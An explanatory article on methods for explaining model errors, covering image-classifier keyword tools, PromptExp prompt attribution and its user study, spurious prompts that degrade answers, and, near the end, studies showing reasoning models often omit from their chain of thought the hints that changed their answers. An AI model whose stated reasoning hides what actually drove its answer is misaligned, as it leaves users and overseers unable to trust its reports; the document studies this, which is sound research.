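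The ant images come from ImageNet, which had no deliberately planted cues. CLIP often labelled ants as bees, and "flower" was a keyword for these errors. It also mistook horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and a stethoscope pictured with a baby for a pacifier. In Dollar Street, a collection of images of household objects from countries with different incomes, "cave" was a keyword for wardrobes that another classifier missed. Wardrobes in poorer countries often stood in dark rooms.

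Kim, Mo and colleagues conclude that CLIP associates flowers with bees more than with ants. This is likely, but they didn't test it by removing the flowers from the images. Ants on flowers might also be smaller in the picture and harder to recognise. Since CLIP produced both the wrong answers and the keyword scores, its association between "flower" and "bee" could by itself have raised the score for "flower". This is less of a concern in general, because other scoring models ranked the keywords for faces and waterbirds in much the same order.

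The method works only if the captions include the relevant cue, and the researchers warn that captions of medical or satellite images may not. It also needs a collection of errors. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for errors by generating images that a classifier strongly assigns to a class and having a language model describe what they share. This can reveal a general bias, but it doesn't explain why the classifier got a particular photograph wrong.

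### A jay taken for a little blue heron

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) explains a classifier's decisions on single images with a method called FaithTrace. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron. Two earlier methods explained the label as "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit almost any bird. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands.

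FaithTrace starts with 130 short phrases for each prediction. A language model suggests 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and a model that also sees the photograph suggests 30. A simple mapping h, fitted on ImageNet photographs, translates the classifier's features z into CLIP's representation, where FaithTrace can compare them with phrases. The influence of a phrase t is:

influence(t) = ∇g(z) · v̂, where v = ∂s(h(z), t)/∂z

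Here s is the similarity between the translated features and the phrase. The vector v is the direction of change in the features that increases this similarity fastest, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The gradient ∇g(z) measures how the score of the predicted class responds to changes in the features. This is the same calculation as in TCAV, except that the direction comes from a phrase instead of a set of example pictures. "Wetland habitat" had an influence of 0.059 on the heron score, while the phrases from the earlier methods had slightly negative influences.

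Yamauchi and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. The *directional score* is the influence itself. For the *influence curve*, they moved the features in larger steps, between 1% and 32% of the length of the feature vector. They measured how much the classifier's confidence in its answer, relative to the strongest alternative, rose when the features moved towards the phrase (insertion) and fell when they moved away (deletion). The table shows the results for 100 images that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had misclassified. The results are averaged over three phrases per image, and the curve values are summed over all steps.

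| Method | Directional score | Share of negative scores | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | −0.027 | 71.3% | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.021 | 25.3% | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| TEXTER | 0.035 | 18.3% | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| FaithTrace | 0.069 | 0.7% | 0.138 | 0.173 |

FaithTrace was also best on the four other networks. But it chooses its phrases by the directional score, so it was bound to do well on that measure. The influence curve is a somewhat more independent test because it uses larger steps and takes the other classes into account, but it uses the same directions. To check whether a direction matches its phrase, the researchers generated images from the shifted features. For "perched on rock", the image showed more rock-like textures.

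Both measures leave the photograph unchanged. Yamauchi and colleagues interpret the jay example as a sign that the classifier relied on a spurious background. A direct test would put the same jay in front of a forest, and a heron in front of the same forest. If the jay's heron score fell sharply, the background would be a likely cause of the mistake. Without that test, "wetland habitat" might mainly reflect what the classifier associates with herons. Both models that wrote the suggested phrases were also given the wrong label as the class name, so their phrases were about herons.

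### Four sources of an error

Even a faithful explanation does not always show whether an error lies in the model or in the label. Kim, Mo and colleagues found ImageNet photographs of bees that were labeled "fly", so the classifier's correct prediction, "bee", was counted as wrong. For another photograph, labeled "computer mouse", the classifier predicted "desktop computer", and both objects were on the desk.

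Suppose a heatmap for an ant labelled as a bee highlights the flower and the insect. At least four situations could produce it:

| Source of the error | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The ant is clearly visible, but the classifier treats the flower as a sign of a bee | Replace the flower and see whether the answer changes |
| Missing ability | The classifier can't tell this kind of ant from a bee on any background | Test it on similar ants without flowers |
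| Wrong label | The insect is a bee | Ask someone who knows insects |
| Ambiguous input | The photograph shows an ant and a bee, or an insect too small to identify | Ask several people to label it independently |

The labels are worth checking first because a wrong label can make a sound classifier look faulty. Adebayo and colleagues deliberately flipped labels and found that heatmaps were little help in detecting the errors. Labeling problems and shortcuts also need different remedies. More photographs of ants on flowers could weaken the shortcut, but they wouldn't settle which object the label should name in an ambiguous photograph.

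Some errors have more than one source. The skin network was trained on only 24 images of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin, so it may never have learned what the rash looks like there. It may also have learned to treat dark skin as evidence for other conditions. The explanation would be "remove dark skin" in both cases.

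## PromptExp: scoring the parts of a prompt

An image classifier learns its task from labelled examples, but a general-purpose language model can sort film reviews without further training if someone describes the task in a prompt. The prompt might contain an instruction ("Answer POSITIVE or NEGATIVE"), a few solved examples and the review itself, called the query. If the answer is wrong, the model may have misread the review, the instruction may be ambiguous, or one of the examples may be misleading. A developer can fix the last two problems by rewriting the prompt, if they know which part to rewrite.

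The output is different too. A classifier produces one score per class, and LIME and heatmaps explain those scores. A language model generates a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. An explanation of the whole answer has to combine all these steps.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the question

Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal which parts matter. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that influence a model's answers but have no apparent connection to the questions. They had a language model write 24 instructions, many in a mysterious or ceremonial style. For school mathematics problems, a filter rejected any instruction with words such as "calculate" or "number". They tried the rest on training questions, had the language model write 24 variations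 on the best five, and did this for three rounds. Then they tested the best instruction on new questions.

They applied the search to four models on seven sets of questions. The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2% with the spurious prompts, 68.0% with PromptWizard, which optimises prompts for a task, and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. For the three smaller models, the spurious prompts were slightly worse than the best alternative.

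The search could also find prompts that made a model's answers worse. Qwen3.5-27B normally answered about 96% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, but one spurious prompt made it get 81% of them wrong. On difficult science questions, another spurious prompt made it choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the direct command "Always pick the first answer". Direct commands worked better in some other cases.

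These prompts were more closely related to the models' behaviour than to the subject of the questions. To get the models to choose option A, the researchers encouraged hints such as "the initial path is the only path". When they tried prompts made up mostly of meaningless strings, Qwen3.5-27B was about as accurate on the science questions (55.2%) as with readable spurious prompts (54.4%), but it chose option A only 56.7% of the time. The wording therefore mattered for option A but apparently not for accuracy. Even the meaningless prompts included instructions to answer directly and in a fixed format, which may explain much of the gain.

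Most prompts worked poorly on kinds of questions other than the one they were found for. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the school mathematics problems with a prompt found for those problems, but 14.2% with a prompt found for medical questions, perhaps because the medical prompt asked for the letter of an option.

These experiments show that a developer can't assume irrelevant-looking text has no effect. A fixed prompt isn't strictly a spurious cue, though, because it is the same for every question and so can't correlate with the right answer.

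### Adding up scores over the answer

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that scores each token of a prompt by its influence on the output. The tool can either aggregate existing explanations or mask tokens.

The aggregation method explains one output token at a time with integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internal workings. It then combines the results:

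imp(pᵢ) = Σₖ wₖ · normalised(mᵢₖ)

Here mᵢₖ is the score of prompt token i in round k, when the model generated its k-th output token, and wₖ is the weight of that round. Normalising removes the scores of tokens the model has already generated and rescales those of the prompt tokens to add up to 1.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "info about US basketball team" and the output begins "referred to as Team USA". The table gives the scores for two rounds. The paper prints 0.25 for "team" in round two, but only 0.10 is consistent with its normalised figures. The last two rows are derived from the published scores.

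| | info | about | US | basketball | team | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round two | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Round two, normalised | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.12 | |
| Round three | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Round three, normalised | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.12 | |
| Average of both rounds | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.12 | |

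To save time, PromptExp uses only five rounds by default. With *equal weighting*, it spaces them evenly, so for an output of 13 tokens it uses rounds 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. With *confidence weighting*, it picks the five tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities and weights each by its probability. Dong and colleagues reason that a confident model has probably understood the prompt better. But a token can also be probable for grammatical reasons, like "to" after "referred".

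Removing the generated tokens also discards some of the prompt's influence. When the model writes "USA", much of the credit may go to "Team", which the model wrote earlier because of the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) solves this by passing that credit back to the prompt. If "Team" received half of the credit for "USA", and "basketball" received 60% of the credit for "Team", then "basketball" would get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the credit for "USA" through "Team". This matters most for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because the prompt may influence the answer mostly through that reasoning.

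### Masking one token at a time

The masking method needs no access to the model's internal workings. PromptExp runs the original prompt, then reruns it once for each token with that token masked, and compares each new output with the original. Dong and colleagues propose three ways to measure the difference.

The *log-probability score* measures how much less probable the original output becomes when token j is masked:

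imp(pⱼ) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ log P(oᵢ | original prompt) − log P(oᵢ | prompt without j) ]

The original output has m tokens, and oᵢ is the i-th. This score can detect a shift too small to change the text.

The *similarity score* needs only the two texts. Another model, SentenceBERT, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and PromptExp calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction:

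imp(pⱼ) = 1 − cosine similarity(new output, original output)

The *token-overlap score* counts shared tokens:

imp(pⱼ) = 1 − (number of shared tokens / number of tokens in the new output)

Suppose masking a word changes the output from "The film is good" to "The film is bad". Three of the four words are the same, so the score based on word overlap is only 0.25, even though the verdict has reversed.

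### From tokens to words, sentences and components

Users can divide the prompt into any parts they like, such as the instruction, each example and the query. PromptExp adds up the token scores in each part:

imp(C) = Σ imp(p), over all tokens p in component C

Summing the token scores within each component makes a long prompt easier to read, but it favours long components. A 20-token instruction whose tokens score 0.03 each gets 0.60, while a five-token query whose tokens score 0.10 each gets 0.50, although each query token matters more.

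Adding up token scores can also give a different result from removing the whole component. If a prompt contains both "Answer in one word" and "Use a single word", masking a token in one sentence may change nothing because the other still applies. Both sentences would then score about zero, even though deleting both could change the answer completely.

Words can also work together, as in the *SPEX* (2025) example of "never" and "fails", which are favourable only in combination. Methods that score words separately give both words credit for the positive sentiment and don't show that it depends on the pair. SPEX masks many combinations of words to find the few that matter. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that SPEX's explanations are about 20% more faithful than separate scores, and that a newer version, ProxySPEX, achieves similar results with a tenth of the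 model calls.

### Tests on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5

Dong and colleagues tested PromptExp on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5, a closed one from OpenAI. Both are much weaker than current models. They could run the aggregation method only on Llama-2, because OpenAI doesn't give users access to GPT-3.5's gradients.

In one test, the models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. PromptExp first determined whether the instruction or the query had the higher total score. The researchers then replaced the highest-scoring words in that component with random words and recorded the *flip rate*, which is how often the model's answer changed. As a control, they replaced the lowest-scoring words instead.

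In the other test, the researchers added the suffix "Give a short answer" to various prompts. If the scores are informative, the output should shrink most when this suffix has a high score. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the suffix's highest token score and the change in output length. As a control, they did the same with the highest token score in the rest of the prompt.

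In the table, the number before each slash is the main result and the number after it is the control.

| Model and method | Flip rate | Correlation with change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, similarity | 0.68 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2, token overlap | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2, log-probability | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.21 / 0.14 |
| Llama-2, aggregation by confidence | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.10 |
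| Llama-2, aggregation with equal weights | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5, similarity | 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5, token overlap | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, log-probability | 0.63 / 0.09 | −0.06 / 0.01 |

The similarity score did best overall, so Dong and colleagues used it in their user study. It clearly separated important from unimportant words on GPT-3.5. On Llama-2, replacing even the lowest-scoring words changed 29% of the answers, so either the scores missed some important words or random replacement words easily changed the model's answers. The correlations with length were weak throughout.

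The log-probability score did not work for the suffix on GPT-3.5. Dong and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's interface, which returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Their way of filling the gaps may have made the problem worse. When an original token was missing from the top 20, they set its log-probability to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. If masking a word lowers a token's probability from 0.80 to 0.001, for example, the log-probability falls by about 6.7, and the word should get a high score. But if the token drops out of the top 20, the formula gives −0.22, as if the masked word had not mattered.

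Aggregation is fast because it explains only five rounds. Llama-2 took 2.05 seconds to generate 30 tokens, and explaining them took 3.84 seconds with equal weights or 3.95 seconds with confidence weights. Masking needs a separate run for each token. For a prompt and an output of 50 tokens each, one run took 4.74 seconds, so 50 runs in sequence would take about four minutes. Dong and colleagues report that processing the masked prompts in batches took about 7 seconds, which is surprisingly fast given that their graphics card could hold only 15 prompts at once.

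### What a changed answer establishes

In the flip test, the words PromptExp ranked highest affected the answer more than those it ranked lowest. This test is fairly easy to pass, because almost any method that ranks "sentiment" above "of" would do well. Replacing randomly chosen words would have been a stricter control. Putting random words in the instruction can also leave the model without a clear task, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily reflect a different reading of the review.

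An unchanged answer can be just as misleading. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours Kalinda and her mother need to complete a 360-piece puzzle if Kalinda adds four pieces a minute and her mother adds two. The correct answer is one hour. The prompt ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests, which the model ignored. Zeng and colleagues removed one component of the prompt at a time and ran each version five times.

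| Removed component | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| Size of the puzzle and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The numbers in the problem had low flip rates, even though the answer can't be calculated without them. Zeng and colleagues think the model fell back on a small, generic number of hours, which usually happened to be 1. The flip rate describes what the model did with the shortened prompt, but it doesn't show how the model solved the original problem. The result for the last component also depends on the rest of the prompt. The answer 30 suggests that, with the request for hours removed, the model sometimes followed the instruction to give a smaller number.

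A document can also get a low score because the model has already learned its contents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods on three models before and after training the models on cybersecurity documents. Agreement between each method's rankings of the passages in a prompt before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages came from the training documents, the best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

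Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. But if a developer wants to know what would happen without the passage, its score should fall once the model can answer without it. The lower score wouldn't mean that the passage is irrelevant. Some of the change may also come from training in general, which a comparison with models trained on unrelated documents could have shown.

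### Cheaper scores for longer prompts

Masking every token is impractical for prompts that contain whole documents. *ContextCite*, also from 2024, reduces the number of runs with a procedure much like LIME's. It removes sentences and records the probability of the original response, according to *SelfCite* (2025). In tests by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite's sentence weights predicted the effects of other random removals well. On one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation was between 0.87 and 0.97 across three datasets. Trinh and colleagues point out that this measure favours ContextCite, because the method itself learns from random removals.

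Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid new removals for each prompt. When a language model generates a token, its many *attention heads* each give weights to the earlier tokens. Simply averaging these weights is unreliable, because some heads draw on relevant text and others don't. The method, called AT2, therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

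score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Attnₕ(s)

Attnₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to passage s, and θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 random removals for each of 2,000 examples. Each explanation then takes less than half the time of one run, and the results are comparable to those of methods that need at least 32 runs per prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to delete unimportant passages from prompts, which improved the models' answers to questions that required facts from two documents.

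AT2 comes with no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one for a method that estimates the effect of removing each token. They treat removal as gradual, with 0 for a token that is fully present and 1 for one that is absent. The slope at the full prompt gives a first estimate for all tokens at once. The method then measures how this slope changes in random directions to correct for curvature, and directly tests the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. To keep errors below about ε, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to:

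√(log(1/ε)) / ε

In this formula, the number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, although each evaluation takes longer when the prompt is longer. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee depends on the model responding smoothly enough as tokens fade out. Their experiments on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, but that is a very small model.

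Users of closed models can't see attention weights or gradients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate model on prompts and responses to recognise which sentences belong together. It uses that model to train an interpreter, which picks out the influential sentences in a new prompt without calling the original model again. Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational because the interpreter learns associations instead of testing each prompt, so a developer would still have to edit the prompt to confirm them.

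None of these scores shows whether a part of the prompt helped or harmed the answer. To measure this, *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) masks each segment of a prompt on the examples that the model got wrong. A segment's score is the average change in error, smoothed over successive versions of the prompt. Suppose the model made 20 mistakes and masking one sentence of the instruction corrects six of them. Before smoothing, that sentence scores −6/20 = −0.30, which makes it a good candidate for rewriting. The developer also has to check the examples that the model got right, because the same sentence may be keeping those answers correct.

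## A misread film review and the case for explaining prompts

Dong and colleagues justify explaining prompts by pointing to what explanations had already done for classifiers. They cite the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME and the one by Haffar and colleagues on misclassified images. Both, they write, demonstrate that explanations can uncover biases or a mismatch between how a model decides and its intended task. They therefore expect PromptExp, their tool for scoring the parts of a prompt, to help people understand a language model's mistakes. The argument needs a second premise that they leave unstated:

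1. Explanations have revealed classifiers that relied on something other than the proper evidence.
2. A prompt-level explanation gives the same kind of information about a language model, because it also measures how parts of the input affect the output.
3. Prompt-level explanations should therefore help people understand why a language model gave a wrong answer.

The first premise is true, although the best-known example, the wolf experiment, involved a cue that anyone could see. The second premise is only partly true.

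### What carries over from classifiers

Deleting part of an input and rerunning the model works with any model, and it can expose strange behaviour in recent language models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, generated by a program called CLADDER. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", its accuracy over another 100 runs fell to about 0%. Yet deleting the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which a formal solution requires, lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

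CLADDER is public, so Clarke and colleagues could also look for patterns in its questions. For some types of question, they could nearly always get the right answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question was about an increase or a decrease. This supports their view that the models use shortcuts, though it doesn't explain why "hard" mattered.

Users of a language model usually can't check for such patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues could count how often "Posting" appeared with each label in their newsgroup messages, but a developer who asks Llama-2 to sort film reviews has no labelled training set to inspect. A language model also takes its task from the prompt, so a mistake may come from the prompt's wording, which can't happen with an ordinary image classifier. And while snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, most words that influence a film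 review's classification are relevant to it, so highlighting them reveals a departure from the task only if the model has combined them wrongly.

### "Fun" and "not"

Dong and colleagues' main example is the review "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it". They asked Llama-2 to analyse its sentiment and respond only with POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. The model answered POSITIVE, but the correct label is NEGATIVE. PromptExp's explanation emphasised "fun movie", and Dong and colleagues conclude that the model overlooked the negative sentiment in "I do not like it".

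The scores came from PromptExp's similarity method, which compares the outputs with and without each token. With a one-word output, there is little to compare. A token scores zero if masking it leaves the answer unchanged, and every token that changes it from POSITIVE to NEGATIVE when masked gets the same score. Other scores occur only if the model writes something else, such as a full sentence.

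A word can therefore influence the answer and still score zero. If the review called the film both "fun" and "charming", and either word alone was enough for POSITIVE, both would score zero, as would two instructions with the same meaning. *JoPA* (2024) describes this problem in a prompt that contained "publishing", "publish" and "book".

The similarity score also can't detect evidence for the answer the model rejected. Masking "not" makes the review more favourable, so a model that has already answered POSITIVE should still answer POSITIVE. The table shows two imaginary models that add up points for a review and answer POSITIVE if the total is above zero.

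| | Full review | "fun" masked | "not" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores "not" | 2, POSITIVE | −1, NEGATIVE | 2, POSITIVE |
| Model that gives "not" too little weight | 1, POSITIVE | −2, NEGATIVE | 3, POSITIVE |

Both models give the same answers throughout, so PromptExp would give them the same explanation, with a high score for "fun" and zero for "not". Such scores therefore don't show that Llama-2 overlooked the second half of the review. PromptExp's log-probability score could distinguish the two models, because masking "not" would make POSITIVE more probable only for the model that took the word into account.

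Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use another method that could help here. They explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(correct token)

Here ℓ is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the source tag on the horse photographs, then divides Δℓ among the input tokens. Words that favoured POSITIVE would get positive relevance scores, and words that favoured NEGATIVE would get negative ones. A relevance score near zero for "not" would be some evidence that the model had ignored it.

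In one example from Tan and colleagues, a small model was told to write a travel itinerary without commas but put one in the first line. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against writing a comma in a larger model from the same series, but not in the small one. Among the mistakes that Tan and colleagues could explain, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. This lends some support to Dong and colleagues' account of the film review.

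But the method applied to only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, often because the researchers found no single replacement token that would have corrected the answer. Among the remaining failures, heatmaps over the input showed what had gone wrong in most cases on three of the four benchmarks, but many mathematical errors stayed unexplained. The explanations were also hard to judge. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases on whether an explanation accounted for a failure.

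### Other explanations of the same mistake

Llama-2 may have made its mistake for several reasons, and small changes to the prompt could help to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Change to the prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable adjective outweighs the reviewer's verdict | Replace "fun" with "new", then with "charming" | NEGATIVE with "new", POSITIVE with "charming" |
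| The model handles "do not like" badly | Replace it with "dislike" | NEGATIVE |
| The first clause counts for more | "I do not like it, although it is a fun movie" | NEGATIVE |
| The model can't tell where the review ends | Put the review in quotation marks | NEGATIVE |
| The model favours the answer listed first | List NEGATIVE before POSITIVE | NEGATIVE |
| "Sentiment" is ambiguous | Ask whether the reviewer liked the film | NEGATIVE |

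The missing quotation marks could plausibly explain the misreading. In the prompt, "I do not like it" runs straight into "and response only with", so the model may have taken the complaint as part of the instruction. For their larger test on film reviews, Dong and colleagues used a clearer layout, with the review before the instruction.

The high score for "fun" narrows the list of possible causes only slightly. If masking the word changed the answer to NEGATIVE, the model can't be answering POSITIVE to everything, but it may still be mildly biased toward the first label. One successful edit wouldn't establish the cause either. Replacing "do not like" with "dislike" removes the negation, but it may also make the wording more negative. A developer would have to try each change on several reviews with the same structure, and Dong and colleagues do not report any such tests.

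Even if "fun" did outweigh everything else, it would be a relevant word given too much weight, like negation in the inference models, rather than a spurious cue.

### What ten developers thought

Dong and colleagues tested how useful PromptExp was to 10 software developers who had worked with language models before. In 20 minutes, each developer rated the accuracy of five explanations, rated how well four others helped them understand a misclassified review, and shortened two prompts with the tool's help.

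The average rating was 3.82 out of 5 for the misclassified reviews and 4.2 for each of the other two tasks. Of the 40 ratings for the misclassified reviews, 27 (67.5%) were favourable, although the paper reports 65%. Seven of the ten developers found the explanation of the "fun movie" review useful.

These ratings are weak evidence that the explanations helped. The study had no control group that saw the same mistakes without explanations or with random highlights. Many people would guess from the review alone that "fun" had misled the model, and might rate an explanation as helpful because it agreed with them. The developers also did not have to diagnose the mistake, so someone who blamed the negation and someone who blamed the missing quotation marks could both have given the explanation a 4. The first author was present to answer questions, which may have raised the ratings.

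In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) show how far ratings and understanding can diverge. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security retirement benefits. During practice, one group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long life should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits. A third group got none.

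In a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had received none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the program.

The participants were not developers, and the explanations taught them a task instead of diagnosing a model's mistake. When asked more directly whether the explanations had helped them understand, people rated the useful ones somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of helpfulness may therefore be more informative than ratings of satisfaction. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) also warns, in its review of earlier research, that people's impressions of explanations may not match their objective benefit.

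A stricter study would ask people to predict what the model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had participants do this before and after they saw explanations, and collected ratings separately. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch the predictions and explanations change. They still predicted the model's answers to new examples only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy. A similar test could have asked PromptExp's developers whether Llama-2 would change its answer if the review said "dull" instead of "fun", or if it had quotation marks.

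The developers' complaints are more informative than their average rating. One said that explanations of long prompts were hard to interpret because they contained so many tokens, and a 33-word programming prompt received only 3.5 for accuracy. Another thought PromptExp gave too much importance to words such as "positive" and "negative" in the instruction. The scoring method probably causes this, since masking one of the permitted answers can easily change what the model writes. A third wanted to see the output for each masked prompt, which would show whether masking "fun" had reversed the verdict or merely changed its format.

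### What a developer can do about it

If quotation marks correct the model's reading of the film review and others like it, the developer can keep them. An explanation can also help someone find a mistake in the prompt. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt for recommending dishes that included the fact that the diner couldn't eat eggs. The model wrote that quiche contains eggs but still suggested trying it.

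In one of the prompt's solved examples, the heatmap highlighted a line about onion soup containing onions, which the imaginary diner disliked. The next line recommended the soup anyway. The heatmap did not highlight this faulty recommendation, but it drew attention close enough for a person to notice it. The developer could then correct the example and run the prompt again.

A model can still be wrong even when its explanation looks better. In another case, Tenney and colleagues removed some calculation notes from a mathematics prompt. The new heatmap concentrated on the right numbers, but the model still got the sum wrong.

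Rewording may also fail when the model has learned to rely on a cue. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) studied multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Its system prompts GPT-4 to list objects that often appear near a target, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then finds photographs with and without each suggested cue, and the system compares how often a model recognises the target. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised 88.0% of everyday objects when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For the newer Qwen3.5, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%.

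These gaps are somewhat inflated because the system picks the cue with the largest difference for each object. Choosing the largest gap from several random rankings of the photographs gave GPT-4o-mini a gap of 10.6 points, about half the 20.4 points found with real cues.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to reduce this reliance by changing the prompt. The table, calculated from their results, compares a plain question with two of the five strategies they tested: asking the model to describe the image first, and warning it about the strongest cue by name. The recognition gap is how much more often the model found the target when the cue was present. The false-sighting gap is how much more often it reported an absent target when the cue was present. Both gaps are in percentage points.

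| Model | Recognition gap: plain | Describe first | Cue named | False-sighting gap: plain | Describe first | Cue named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.2 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 6.2 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 8.1 |

No prompting strategy closed either gap, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting can't remove the problem. Describing the image first roughly halved the false-sighting gap for all three models but more than doubled the recognition gap for two of them. A more general warning about misleading backgrounds increased the false-sighting gap for every model.

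Part of the reliance seems to arise before the model combines the image with the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers Qwen2-VL uses to represent images, without its language component. The classifiers' average recognition gap was similar to the full model's, although the gaps for individual objects matched only loosely. If the representation of a hydrant in a warehouse is already poor, a better question can't restore the missing information. The developer would need to retrain the model, choose another one or have a person check photographs from unusual settings.

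## Language models that leave the deciding cue out of their explanations

A developer who wants to know why Llama-2 called an unfavourable film review POSITIVE could also ask it. This takes one more prompt, while masking the prompt's tokens can take dozens of runs, and the answer comes in ordinary sentences. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can help the model work out its answer. But either kind of text can leave out the cue that decided the answer.

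In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a few solved examples, with the options in the examples reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The answer's position is a spurious cue because it has nothing to do with the questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), cues of this kind systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

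### Hints that changed the answer

Later models learned to reason at length through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two such models were more open about the cues they used. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

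Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and a case counted only if the model changed its answer to that option after seeing the hint. The five text-based hints produced 10,276 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

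The table also shows results from a second method, which first searched for keywords and passed only unclear cases to three other language models.

| What the hint told the model | Changed answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
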